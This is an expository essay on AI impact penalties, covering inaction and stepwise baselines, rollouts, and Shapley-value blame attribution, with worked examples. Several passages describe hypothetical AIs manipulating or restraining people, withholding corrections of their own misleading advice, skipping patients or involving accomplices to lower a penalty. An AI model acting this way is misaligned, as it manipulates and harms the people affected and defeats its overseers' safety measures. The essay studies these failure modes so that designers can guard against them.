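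In an earlier discussion, Turner had given little weight to the possibility that responsibility is bound up with ethics and has no compact definition. After working through the three schemes, he was somewhat more pessimistic. He still hoped for a rule that limits what the players know at each step, or one resembling the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

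Exempting people does not necessarily turn a harmless AI into a manipulator. Turner thought that an AI with good goals would stay good under the rule, and that an AI with bad goals would be about as dangerous as without a penalty. In the shelf example, the AI turns to Hugh only because it wants the shelf empty. But impact measures are meant for cases where the AI's goals are wrong, so one that stops working in those cases has lost most of its purpose.

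### Krakovna's trade-off

Krakovna agreed that the incentive to steer people could be very bad. She doubted the other half of Turner's trade-off because restraining people is itself a large effect. She proposed a different trade-off instead.

| Baseline | Undoing its own work | Manipulating people |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | can give a reason to | penalized |
| Stepwise | probably gives no reason to | not penalized |

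She limited this to penalties that count reversible effects. A measure that doesn't count them, such as the version of relative reachability that left the rescued vase safe, could use the inaction baseline and avoid both problems in the table. But it would miss every influence that people can still reverse.

The evidence is stronger for the offsetting column than for the manipulation column. Agents have offset in gridworld experiments, but the people in those gridworlds are scripted and can't be persuaded of anything, so the manipulation column is based on the baseline's arithmetic. That arithmetic is simple enough to trust about the incentive, but it doesn't show how often a trained agent would find a plan that involves manipulating people.

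What a designer should do depends on which version is right. If the inaction baseline's main fault is offsetting, a better task reward can fix much of it, as Krakovna later proposed, and the designer can keep the baseline that penalizes manipulation. If its main fault is that the AI gains from restricting people, rewarding a finished task for longer doesn't remove that motive. The bolted desks suggest that Turner's worry still applies, at least for narrow restraints.

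Krakovna wondered in 2018 whether some combination of the two baselines could avoid the trade-off. Her later idea of restarting the inaction baseline at each reward is one such combination, which she calls a kind of hybrid in a 2020 post signed Vika. It works in the shelf example. The AI gets its 5 points when Hugh knocks the vase off, and until then the baseline is still a history in which the AI left Hugh alone. If the measure compares the two histories by rollout before the baseline restarts, as the post recommends, the AI is penalized 6 points for the vase. It loses a point overall, so it has no reason to involve Hugh. The hybrid gives less protection against influence that takes effect after the reward, because the measure can detect that influence only by forecasting it.

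### Charging for influence when the AI exerts it

Inaction rollouts are the main reply to the objection that the stepwise baseline rewards steering people, because they add Hugh's predicted reaction to the penalty as soon as the AI speaks to him.

With the weights that Krakovna and colleagues use, a lasting change that begins $n$ steps after the action adds up to

$$\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^k=\gamma^n$$

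times its full size. If the AI discounts its task reward by the same $\gamma$, the 5 points are worth $5\gamma^n$ when it speaks to Hugh, and the charge is $6\gamma^n$. The balance is $-\gamma^n$, which is negative however long Hugh takes. With $\gamma=0.9$, the AI loses 1 point by breaking the vase itself, 0.9 if Hugh does it one step later, and about 0.35 if he does it ten steps later. Acting through Hugh is cheaper than acting directly, but it never becomes worthwhile.

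Spreading its influence over several steps doesn't help the AI either. Suppose Hugh needs three messages before he is likely to break the vase. He would break it with probability 0.1 if the AI stopped after the first message, 0.4 if it stopped after the second, and 0.9 after the third. The penalty for each message is the increase in probability it causes, so the total is $0.1+0.3+0.5=0.9$. Ignoring differences in delay, a single message with the same final result would have received the same penalty.

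These results hold only if the forecast runs at least as long as people take to respond. If the forecast covers only nine steps and Hugh acts on the twelfth, the penalty is 0, while the discounted reward is still $5\times0.9^{12}$, or about 1.4. Nine steps may cover everything of interest in a gridworld, but a person might think about a suggestion for months before acting on it.

They also need an accurate model of people, but an error doesn't always help the AI's plan. If the AI uses the same forecast for its reward and its penalty, underestimating Hugh's suggestibility shrinks both. If Hugh would act one step after the message, and the AI estimates the probability that he acts as $\hat p$, the plan is worth $4.5\hat p-5.4\hat p$, which is negative for any $\hat p$ above zero.

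The error becomes dangerous when the AI learns its reward from experience and takes only the penalty from a forecast. Suppose Hugh really complies 80% of the time. The AI learns from repeated attempts that asking him is worth $0.8\times4.5=3.6$ points. If the forecast puts his compliance at 50%, the penalty is only $0.5\times5.4=2.7$ points, so asking him yields a net gain of 0.9. There is a net gain whenever the forecast is below about 67%. Agents that use Q-learning learn their rewards from experience, and outside a gridworld nobody has a perfect simulator to keep the forecast accurate.

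Krakovna raised a more general version of this concern in 2018. A penalty that depends on a model misses effects too complex to model, so it favours plans whose harm the model can't predict. She also described a case where the forecast is right but the penalty is still unwanted. In a vase factory, the AI's job may be to put vases on a conveyor belt that carries them to the next stage of production. Influencing people can also be part of the job, as when an AI trains new staff. The task reward then has to outweigh the penalty, because the forecast doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation.

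The difficulty also arises when the AI acts through agents other than humans. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong found that a stepwise penalty fails to restrain an AI when another agent pursues its goals. Krakovna replied that rollouts restore the penalty if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that are sensitive to the other agent's actions.

### Taking back a bad suggestion

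Even with a perfect forecast, the AI has no reason to undo an influence it has already exerted, just as the car had no reason to brake at the red light. By 2020 Krakovna had restated her trade-off more generally, replacing manipulation with delayed effects.

Suppose the AI tells Hugh, wrongly, that a vase is worthless. State 1 is the world just after the AI speaks. Unless the AI corrects itself before state 3, Hugh throws the vase out, and the vase is gone from state 4 onwards. The vase counts as 1 and Hugh's opinion counts as 0. The penalty applies at states 1 to 6, and the rollouts use a discount factor of 0.9.

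| Measure | AI says nothing more | AI corrects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 3.0 | 0 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all change | 0.73 | 1.63 |
| Turner's rule, with Hugh's reaction counted | 1 | 0 |
| Turner's rule, with Hugh's reaction exempt | 0 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the AI gets a penalty of 0.73 for misleading Hugh, and correcting him later doesn't reduce it. Under the all-change rule, the correction adds another 0.90, because it stops Hugh from throwing the vase out. So an AI that discovers its mistake in time has no reason to tell Hugh, and under the all-change rule it has a reason not to.

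Turner's rule does better if it counts Hugh's reaction. The step that removed the false penalty for the caught vase also removes the penalty for the bad advice once the AI has corrected it. The rule also gives an AI a reason to close the front door on its way to the store and no reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline achieves both results. However, the gridworld experiments on baselines didn't include this rule, and it requires a complete prediction of both the AI's own plan and Hugh's behavior.

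It also has a drawback that Turner identified a few weeks later, when he listed what an impact measure ought to do. He wanted the measure to penalize any plan that would do serious damage if someone switched the AI off halfway. An AI that pushes a vase off a table, intending to catch it, has such a plan, but Turner's earlier rule doesn't penalize it. Rollouts penalize the push immediately because they assume that the AI stops there. This assumption makes the AI cautious about plans that would do damage if interrupted, but it also means that the AI can't cancel the penalty by putting things right later.

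### Returning people to the penalty

When Turner introduced AUP that September, he stopped trying to separate the AI's effects from Hugh's. He argued that an AI can shift blame onto other people only if the measure divides credit among agents, which AUP doesn't do. With a long enough forecast, Hugh's reaction counts whenever it changes what the AI could achieve. This increases the penalty for steering him, but it also gives the AI a reason to limit his reactions beforehand, which was the problem with the bolted desks.

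Turner proposed a further safeguard against that: a prohibitive penalty for any action that doesn't improve the AI's prospects on its own task, compared with doing nothing. This would rule out bolting down the desks, which doesn't help the AI move a printer. But it would let an AI that needs the shelf empty for its task persuade Hugh to clear it. It would not let the AI tell him that the vase was valuable after all, because that doesn't help with the task.

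## What counts as doing nothing when people expect the AI to act?

Turner raised a problem with the inaction baseline in his 2018 exchange with Krakovna. People would notice if an AI they had just installed did nothing. When people picture a world where the AI stayed idle, he wrote, they usually imagine that everyone carried on as usual. He thought the AI's makers would more likely decide that the design had failed and try another. The baseline would then include whatever the second AI did.

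Suppose a library installs an AI to tidy its catalogue. The impact measure counts a roomful of old ledgers as 1 and penalizes differences from the baseline in either direction on days 1 to 5. If the AI does nothing, the librarians replace it on day 3 with another product, which throws the ledgers out the same day.

| Librarians' response to an idle AI | Penalty if the AI throws the ledgers out on day 1 | Penalty if it leaves them alone |
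|---|---|---|
| They do nothing | 5 | 0 |
| They install the other product | 2 | 3 |

If the librarians would have installed the other product, the AI gets a lower penalty for destroying the ledgers than for sparing them. A losses-only rule removes the penalty for sparing them, but the penalty for destroying them is still only 2.

Turner added that the replacement might have an impact penalty too, so it would also have to predict what would happen if it did nothing and its makers altered and restarted it. He didn't know where this series of replacements would end, but guessed that the result would be a completely different kind of AI.

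He thought his own rule for the game with Hugh didn't have this fault. For each move, the rule compares two simulations in which the AI ends up idle, so its makers' disappointment appears in both. The stepwise baseline without rollouts also avoids the problem, as long as nobody replaces an AI for pausing for one step. Rollouts bring the problem back because they forecast what happens if the AI stays idle. With a discount factor of 0.9, throwing the ledgers out on day 1 incurs a penalty of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, compared with 1 if the librarians never replaced the AI.

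### A signal that can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed a way to define the world without the AI. In their setup, the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire, and part of the route is a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI's impact is the difference between the world we would expect given that the signal arrives ($X$) and the one we would expect given that it doesn't ($\neg X$).

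Without such a device, we have to imagine why the AI did nothing before we can say what would have happened, and the reason affects the answer. People would redesign the AI if it were faulty, but probably not if its owners had lost interest. The gas provides a reason unrelated to the AI's quality or anyone's plans, much as a coin toss can decide which patients in a trial get a drug. The chance of failure can be tiny, because the probability of an event given $\neg X$ doesn't depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

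One of their penalties describes the world by a list $V$ of millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the brightness of the night at the South Pole. It then takes the largest difference in probability for any set of values $v$:

$$R=\max_v\,\bigl|P(V=v\mid X)-P(V=v\mid \neg X)\bigr|.$$

Suppose the list had only one entry, whether the library still has its ledgers in a year. If the probability that it does is 0.90 with the AI on and 0.97 with it off, $R$ is 0.07.

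Comparing probabilities also avoids penalizing the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's changed mood decides a close election that any number of small events could have swung. If nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would help, the AI's presence barely changes either candidate's probability of winning.

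The signal determines which two worlds to compare, but people can still react when it fails. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that people would question their probability estimates and probably try to turn the AI on again. If people succeeded the next day, the baseline would contain the same AI running one day late. If the AI threw out the ledgers in both worlds, a comparison a year later would show almost no impact.

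The footnote cites a forum post, *humans get different counterfactuals*, to address the case where people conclude that something is wrong. The post adds an earlier stage that blocks the signal 1% of the time. The AI's penalty still depends on the rare failure at the second stage, but people can't tell which stage failed. If the second stage fails once in a million times, people who find the AI off should think the first stage is about 10,000 times more likely to be responsible. They would then react as they would to an ordinary mishap. A 1% chance is also high enough for them to prepare, perhaps by committing in advance not to try again immediately.

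This makes people's reactions more predictable without removing them. The baseline is now a world where people expected an AI, didn't get one and kept a promise to wait. The librarians have no reason to think the design is bad, but their catalogue is still untidy, and they may buy the other product. Turner's objection is therefore weaker, but it still applies.

People may also react to the AI being on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing it in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. But once it does something noticeable, news of it might spread and influence economic policy or the future development of AI. They accept that there may then be no penalty weight at which the AI is useful without having a large impact.

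### An AI at the wheel

Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. If the AI spills coffee in the car, the stepwise baseline adds no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too.

The all-change rule makes this worse. Suppose the car counts as 10 and the coffee as 0.2, and letting go of the wheel at any bend destroys both at once. The rollouts use a discount factor of 0.9. When the AI steers round a bend, the car and coffee survive one step longer than in the baseline, because in the forecast the AI then lets go and crashes. That extra step has a weight of 0.1, so the AI is penalized $0.1\times10.2=1.02$ for each bend it steers round safely. If it spills the coffee, the penalty per bend falls to 1.00, because the coffee is no longer there to survive the extra step.

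In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna pointed out the repeated penalty for steering and called it a general problem with rollouts that needs fixing. The penalty can give the AI a reason to build a second AI to drive. Once the second AI is driving, the first AI's inaction would no longer cause a crash, so it stops being penalized for steering. Persuading a passenger to drive would also stop the penalties.

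Turner blamed the forecast and thought it needed a more suitable inaction policy. Lindner and colleagues also want forecasts that let the AI keep acting, perhaps by following its current policy. They note that without such forecasts, an AI that jumps can't plan its landing. But changing only the forecast that follows the AI's own action would increase the penalty on the winding road. The car would stay intact throughout that forecast and be wrecked throughout the other, so the all-change penalty would rise from 1.02 to 10.2 per bend. The designer would also have to change what the no-op means.

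If the AI starts with a parked car, the inaction baseline correctly counts the spilled coffee as a loss, because in that baseline the car never leaves the garage. The AI also incurs no penalty for avoiding a crash, since the baseline doesn't include one. Lindner and colleagues point out that this fails if the AI takes over from a human while the car is moving. Doing nothing from the start would then also lead to a crash.

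### What another driver does to you

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the same choice with Krakovna from the affected person's point of view. Krakovna first defended the stepwise baseline with an example in which one passenger on a crowded bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. To separate the first passenger's impact on you from the thief's, she would imagine the first passenger doing nothing while the thief still takes your wallet.

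Shah replied that the method gives strange results for driving. If doing nothing means that the other drivers fall unconscious, the baseline contains many accidents and a huge traffic jam. Compared with that baseline, every driver who stays awake has an enormous impact on you just by driving normally.

Krakovna suggested comparing the other driver with one who never left the garage. Shah had two objections. First, a training episode has a clear start, but a person's life has no obvious moment from which to imagine inaction. Second, if the other drivers had all stayed at home, the roads would always be empty, so ordinary traffic would count as an impact on you because it stops you from driving at 120 miles per hour.

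He preferred to compare what drivers do with what you expected them to do. By this measure, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls unconscious and causes an accident has a large one. This matches how people talk about impact better than comparing with either kind of inaction does.

Krakovna answered that expected behaviour is also a counterfactual, and one that requires a lot of information from people. She added that people may not have a single expectation, since even when someone's conduct surprised her, part of her often thought she should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that his baseline would be hard to code. He had meant it to describe what people call impactful, and had not claimed that it would work as a penalty. But he thought the driving example still counted against the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline was probably not the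 final answer.

### After people have come to rely on the AI

The more people adapt to an AI, the more its stopping now differs from its never having started. Suppose a clinic's AI reminds 200 patients each day to take their pills. Before the clinic installed it, nurses phoned everyone. Five years later, most of those nurses have other jobs, and patients who get no reminder miss their dose.

If the AI stops sending reminders for a day, 200 patients miss a dose. The stepwise baseline gives this a penalty of 0, because stopping is the no-op. Under a losses-only rule, the AI can skip five patients without penalty, since those five would also have missed their dose if it had done nothing. Under the all-change rule, the AI incurs a penalty for every patient it reminds, so it can reduce the penalty by skipping some of them.

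When the AI takes over the nurses' work, it incurs a penalty for making people depend on it, provided the rollouts are long enough. If it later fails to do that work, it incurs no further penalty for the resulting harm, as with the open front door.

The inaction baseline does penalize the AI for abandoning the patients, because the nurses would still be phoning them if the clinic had never installed the AI. But after five years, that hypothetical world differs from the real one in other ways too. It has different staff, and perhaps a different building and different patients. All those differences count towards the penalty, and the AI has to estimate them.

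A world without the AI also keeps changing because people keep working on it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives that world its own transition rule, separate from the rules for the AI's actions. In the paper's small grid example, the world without the AI is worth about 7.8 to the designer. About 4.1 of this comes from the state people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they go on to make, so a comparison with a world where nothing changes would miss nearly half the value. The paper uses the 7.8 total to separate beneficial deployments from harmful ones. The total is measured from when the AI becomes available, so it describes a clinic that never installed the AI rather than one that has just lost it.

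### Replacing the no-op

In the winding road example, Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a modest default such as following the road, but they say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe default for each job, which takes time and isn't always possible. They regard choosing a safe default as an open problem that designers must solve before using impact penalties on tasks that need continuous control. Turner suggested training a less capable policy and using its actions in place of the no-op.

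In the clinic, a modest default might be to resend yesterday's reminders, which would miss three patients who joined today. Another baseline is what patients expect, which is that everyone gets a reminder. A third is to imagine the AI handing the day's work to the one remaining nurse, who has time to phone 40 people. The table counts only today's missed doses under a losses-only rule. Some entries are averages because the five forgotten patients are chosen at random.

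| Comparison | AI reminds everyone | AI forgets five patients | AI stops for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI never installed | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Resend yesterday's reminders | 0 | 4.9 | 197 |
| What patients expect | 0 | 5 | 200 |
| Hand over to the nurse | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The modest default works well here, but the AI isn't penalized for any harm built into that default, such as the harm from ignoring the three new patients.

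Using expected behaviour as the baseline also answers Turner's objection. The librarians expected a tidy catalogue and an untouched room of ledgers, so the baseline contains no replacement AI. However, *Explicable Policy Search*, which concerns machines that work alongside people, warns that human expectations can rest on a partial or inaccurate understanding of the task. A patient who doesn't know that two drugs interact badly will expect reminders for both, so an AI that held one back would depart from the baseline. Expectations also adapt to the AI's record. If it forgot five patients every day for a year, people might come to expect that, and the penalty for forgetting them would disappear.

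Armstrong and Levinstein come closest to a baseline of deferring to a human when they suggest putting a person or chatbot in the box with the AI. If the signal fails, this substitute sends a message instead, so a sensible message no longer reveals that the AI is on. But the AI can then minimize its penalty by imitating the substitute perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the substitute.

To avoid this, they compare only worlds where the task succeeded. Suppose the task is to pick the best of a thousand stocks, and a random pick goes out if the AI is off. A year later, the owners announce whether the pick beat all the others. The penalty compares worlds where the AI was on with worlds where it was off, counting only those in which the owners announce a success. The owners profit in both, so the AI isn't penalized for making them rich, only for anything else it changes. A random pick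 would succeed one time in a thousand, and the AI makes that outcome much more likely.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a different way to involve a human, in which the AI treats a high penalty as a sign to ask its designer for feedback. This needs someone who can answer in time, which is unlikely in the middle of a bend. A baseline in which the AI hands over the work also needs someone who can still do it. If the clinic's last nurse retired without a successor, every figure in the bottom row of the table would fall to 0, the same as for the no-op.

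## Can an effect be divided between the AI and the people who responded to it?

An impact measure compares what happens with a baseline and penalizes the AI for the whole difference. That can seem unfair when a person's reaction caused much of the damage. The alternative is to divide the damage and penalize the AI only for its share.

Suppose a bank's AI posts a public notice advising the bank to close a branch, and the branch manager then decides whether to close it. The notice alone unsettles some customers, which counts as damage of 1. A closure without notice does damage of 2, because customers have to travel further. If the AI posts the notice and the manager then closes the branch, people conclude that the bank is in trouble, and the damage is 4.

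| | Branch stays open | Branch closes |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts nothing | 0 | 2 |
| AI posts the notice | 1 | 4 |

In reality the AI posts the notice and the manager closes the branch. To work out the AI's charge, a designer imagines a history without the notice and has to decide what the manager does in it. If her action can change, and she closes the branch only on the AI's advice, the branch stays open and the damage falls from 4 to 0, so the AI's charge is 4. The inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline with rollouts both let people's actions change in this way.

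The designer could instead hold her action fixed at its default, which is to keep the branch open. The measure then compares an open branch with a notice to an open branch without one, and the charge is 1. Holding her action fixed at what she actually did keeps the branch closed in both histories, and the charge is $4-2=2$.

The notice alone does damage of 1 and the closure alone does 2, which leaves one unit of the 4 unexplained. That unit is an *interaction*, which appears only when the notice and the closure both happen. No further fact about the bank would show whose it is, so any division needs a rule for it. The charge of 1 leaves the interaction out, and the charge of 2 includes all of it. The Shapley value, the sharing rule that Turner mentioned in *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, splits it equally and charges the AI 1.5.

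The manager may also be less predictable than this. Suppose she closes the branch with probability $p$ if she sees the notice and $q$ if she doesn't. When her action can change, the expected charge is

$$(1+3p)-2q=(1+q)+3(p-q).$$

The term $1+q$ is what the notice would add if it had no influence on her. The difference $p-q$ is the AI's influence, and it is multiplied by 3 because a closure adds 3 once the notice is up.

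### Splitting an effect by its route

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides an effect according to the causal path it takes. The method starts from a record $\tau$ of everything that happened, ending in the outcome $y$, and replaces one agent's action with an alternative $a$.

The *total counterfactual effect* lets everything afterwards change. If $Y_a$ is the outcome after the alternative action, it is

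$$\text{TCFE}=\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau]-y.$$

The *total agent-specific effect* is the part that travels through later decisions. The original action stays in place, but from then on every agent acts as it would have acted after $a$. With $Y_I$ for the outcome of this mixed history,

$$\text{ASE}=\mathbb{E}[Y_I\mid\tau]-y.$$

The *state-specific effect* is the part that occurs through changes in the state of the world. Here $a$ replaces the original action, but every later action stays as recorded.

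The two parts don't add up to the total effect when there is an interaction. For example, suppose the AI posts nothing in the record, and let $a$ be posting the notice. The total effect is 4. The agent-specific effect is 2, because the manager closes the branch as if she had read a notice that nobody posted. The state-specific effect is 1, for a notice at a branch that stays open. The parts add up to 3, which is 1 less than the total because neither part includes the interaction.

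Triantafyllou and colleagues recover it by measuring the state-specific effect in reverse. They ask what would change if the action went back from $a$ to the original while everyone went on acting as they would after $a$:

$$\text{r-SSE}=\mathbb{E}[Y_I\mid\tau]-\mathbb{E}[Y_a\mid\tau].$$

Their theorem states that

$$\text{TCFE}=\text{ASE}-\text{r-SSE}.$$

The proof takes one line, because subtracting the second expression from the first cancels $\mathbb{E}[Y_I\mid\tau]$. In the example, r-SSE is $2-4=-2$, and $2-(-2)=4$.

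The theorem accounts for the whole effect, but how much of it belongs to the manager depends on the direction of the comparison.

| Comparison | Total change in damage | Through the manager | Through the state of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI acts: add the notice | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| After the branch closes: remove the notice | −4 | −3 | −1 |

An AI that calculates its penalty before acting would count the interaction in the world's share of the effect, while an auditor reviewing the same events afterward would count it in the manager's.

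"Agents" in these definitions includes the AI, since its own later actions may change too. A designer who wants only the people's part needs a narrower quantity. An earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), defines one for any chosen group. The first history it uses is the record, and the second contains the alternative action. The third keeps the original action, but the chosen group acts as it does in the second history while everyone else acts as in the record. The effect is the difference in outcome between the third history and the record.

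An older method, path-specific effects, uses only two histories and can miss influence that passes through the world before it reaches a person. For example, suppose a clinician ignores an AI's recommendations and looks only at the patient. A different treatment from the AI would still change the patient's condition, and so the clinician's later decisions, but the natural two-history measure of the clinician's part of the effect is always 0.

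### Two test worlds

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the decomposition in a gridworld where a language-model planner tells two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. In the recorded run, both robots collected pink objects. The researchers then made the second robot pick up a green one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. In one sampled pair of runs, this change raised the total reward from 183.2 to 199.0. As in the bank example, the agent-specific and forward state-specific effects didn't add up to the total, while the theorem's two parts did.

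They repeated the experiment but changed the planner's instruction instead of the robot's choice. The total effect was the same, but this time all of it went through the second robot's actions, because the planner cannot move anything itself. The same would be true of any AI that only gives advice. The bank's notice did some damage by itself, but a private message to the manager would have had an effect only through her.

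The other test world simulates the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments and a clinician accepts or overrides it. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. In one failed case, the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate that the patient would then have had an 82% chance of recovery. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37.4 (45.6%) came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 (54.4%) from the change in the patient's condition.

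Across 600 failed cases, they found 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The clinician's and the AI's separate effects did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. Interactions can therefore be much larger than the single unit in the bank example.

*Agent-Specific Effects* reports a similar experiment with 9,197 alternative actions that varied how often the clinician trusted the AI. At a trust level of 0.6, the clinician's part was above 0.75 for close to 40% of the AI's alternative recommendations, so much of the benefit of those recommendations would have come from the clinician's response. The clinician's average part shrank as trust rose and was 0 at full trust.

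The researchers see this as a point in the method's favour, since it could reveal how far a clinician trusts an AI. It is less reassuring when the method is used for a penalty. A clinician who always obeys the AI is assigned none of the effect, while a robot that always obeys the planner is assigned all of it. This is because accepting a recommendation is a no-op in the hospital simulator, where the AI's treatment goes ahead unless the clinician intervenes, whereas the robot has to carry out its instructions. If the clinician had to administer each treatment, the effect would pass through the clinician too. A designer could therefore shift attribution of an effect from the AI to a person by adding a button that the person must press.

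### What the estimates assume

All these quantities depend on what particular people would have done if events had gone differently. *Agent-Specific Effects* proves that ordinary records cannot determine the agent-specific effect when the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Randomized experiments don't solve the problem either, because nobody can observe the same manager on the same day both with and without the notice.

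Both papers therefore add two assumptions. The first is that the chance factors behind different decisions and events are independent, so no hidden cause influences several of them at once. The second, *noise monotonicity*, is that the possible values of each action and event can be ranked so that a higher draw of chance never leads to a lower-ranked value, whatever the circumstances.

Suppose 20% of managers close their branches without a notice and 70% close them with one. One way to model this assumes that "close" ranks above "stay open" and that each manager has a number between 0 and 1 for her inclination to close. Managers above 0.8 then close without a notice, and managers above 0.3 close with one, so everyone who would close unprompted would also close when advised. The percentages would also fit a group in which some contrary managers close only when nobody advises it, but then the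 notice would have persuaded more of the others. The data can't rule this out, because every multi-agent model of this kind has a version that satisfies the assumption and produces the same records. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest bounds instead of single figures when the assumption isn't made.

The researchers tested how a wrong assumption would affect their estimates in a small simulated world where six agents move through a network and try to finish evenly spread out. Because they knew the true model, they could compare their estimates with the correct values for 854 alternative actions. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies had little effect on accuracy, but a wrong ranking of the actions could make the estimates much less accurate. In the sepsis simulator, where they didn't know the true causal model, five other randomly chosen rankings gave similar average results. A good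 average would not be enough for a penalty, which has to be accurate in a single case involving one manager and one notice.

### Sharing the damage with the Shapley value

The Shapley value adds the contributions one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each party the average of what it adds. For party $i$ among $n$ parties,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

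where $S$ runs over every group that doesn't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the damage done by that group's contributions alone. The AI's notice adds 1 if it comes before the closure in the order and 2 if it comes after, for an average of 1.5. The closure adds 2 or 3, for an average of 2.5. These shares are also the averages of the two rows in the earlier table, because the Shapley value gives equal weight to both directions of comparison.

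The shares always add up to the whole, and parties that contribute equally get equal shares. The rule also works in a case where the usual baselines fail. Suppose two AIs each send the manager a message, either message would have been enough to make her close the branch, and the damage is 4 whether she receives one or both. Removing either message alone leaves the damage at 4, so the inaction baseline attributes none of it to either AI. If the manager's compliance is treated as part of the background, the Shapley value attributes 2 to each AI.

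It doesn't remove the need for a baseline, however. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example with two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second fails with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, so they crash. To calculate what one car contributed, Mu and Najib have to decide what the other would have done, and they assume that it would have done whatever made a crash least likely. The first car's share is then

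$$\tfrac12(1-0.2)+\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)=0.64,$$

and the second car's is 0.24. The first car gets more of the responsibility because it had a better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because the cars would have crashed with probability 0.12 even if both had braked. A different assumption about the absent car would give different shares.

Mu and Najib also turn the share into a penalty. Each agent maximizes its payoff minus a weight $\lambda$ times its responsibility, the same form as an impact measure. Whether this penalty would restrain an AI that works through people depends on what counts as a person's contribution.

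In the earlier example with Hugh, an AI earns 5 points for an empty shelf, and knocking the vase off it counts as 6 points of damage. Asking Hugh to clear the shelf does no damage by itself, and when Hugh knocks off the vase, the damage is 6 with or without the request. The request adds nothing whichever action is counted first, so the Shapley value assigns the AI 0 damage and the AI keeps all 5 points. The gridworld experiment had the same result. When the second robot picked up the green object and the planner gave it a new destination, the Shapley value assigned all of the agents' part of the effect to the robot and none to the planner.

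The rule treats Hugh's act as an independent contribution, even though he acts only because the AI asked him. Mu and Najib's framework avoids part of this problem because it treats strategies, rather than single acts, as contributions. Hugh's contribution would then be his willingness to clear the shelf when asked, which does no damage unless somebody asks. The AI's share rises to 3, but asking Hugh still gives it a net gain of 2 points. Only the total counterfactual effect, which counts the full 6 against the AI, makes asking Hugh a net loss.

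The bank example shows how each rule handles the difference between persuaded and default behaviour. The Shapley value in the table counts the closure itself as the manager's contribution.

| How the designer treats the closure | Manager closes only if advised | Manager would have closed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Her action can change | 4 | 2 |
| Her action stays at its default | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 |

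Letting her action change is the only method that penalizes the AI more for causing the closure by persuading her than for worsening a closure that would have happened anyway. The Shapley value penalizes both equally, and holding her action at its default penalizes causing the closure less.

An AI could also dilute its Shapley share by involving more people. If damage of 4 happens only when the AI and $n$ people all take part, the AI's share is $4/(n+1)$, which is 2 with one accomplice and 1 with three. People's judgments of causality can shift in a similar way. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), describing an AI of medium agency as several components led participants to give lower causal ratings to both the AI and the human involved, although they had not been told that the ratings had to add up to a fixed total.

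### Better conduct, more blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found another fault in the Shapley value that matters for a penalty. They measure blame by how much better the outcome could have been, and show that the Shapley value can increase an agent's blame when that agent behaves better and everyone else behaves as before.

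In a hypothetical example, a greenhouse boiler is failing overnight, and the AI has time either to cover some plants or to write repair instructions for the night watchman. Covering plants reduces the damage from 10 to 9. The instructions would prevent all the damage if the watchman read them, but he never reads messages.

If the AI writes the instructions, the damage is 10, but its Shapley blame is only 0.5. This is the average of 1, the damage it could have prevented by choosing better given the watchman's habits, and 0, the damage it could have prevented if he had read the instructions. If the AI covers the plants, the damage is 9 and its blame is 4.5. This is the average of 0, because it could not have done better with this watchman, and 9, because the instructions would have prevented another 9 with a watchman who reads them. The penalty would therefore push the AI towards writing instructions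 that it knows nobody will read.

A simpler rule, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call marginal contribution, doesn't have this fault. It holds every other agent's policy fixed and blames an agent for how much it could have improved the outcome by changing its own. The AI's blame is 1 for the instructions and 0 for covering the plants. Fixing a person's policy doesn't fix her action, because a manager whose policy is to close the branch when advised will keep it open if the notice never goes up. The rule therefore assigns the AI the full 4 in the bank example.

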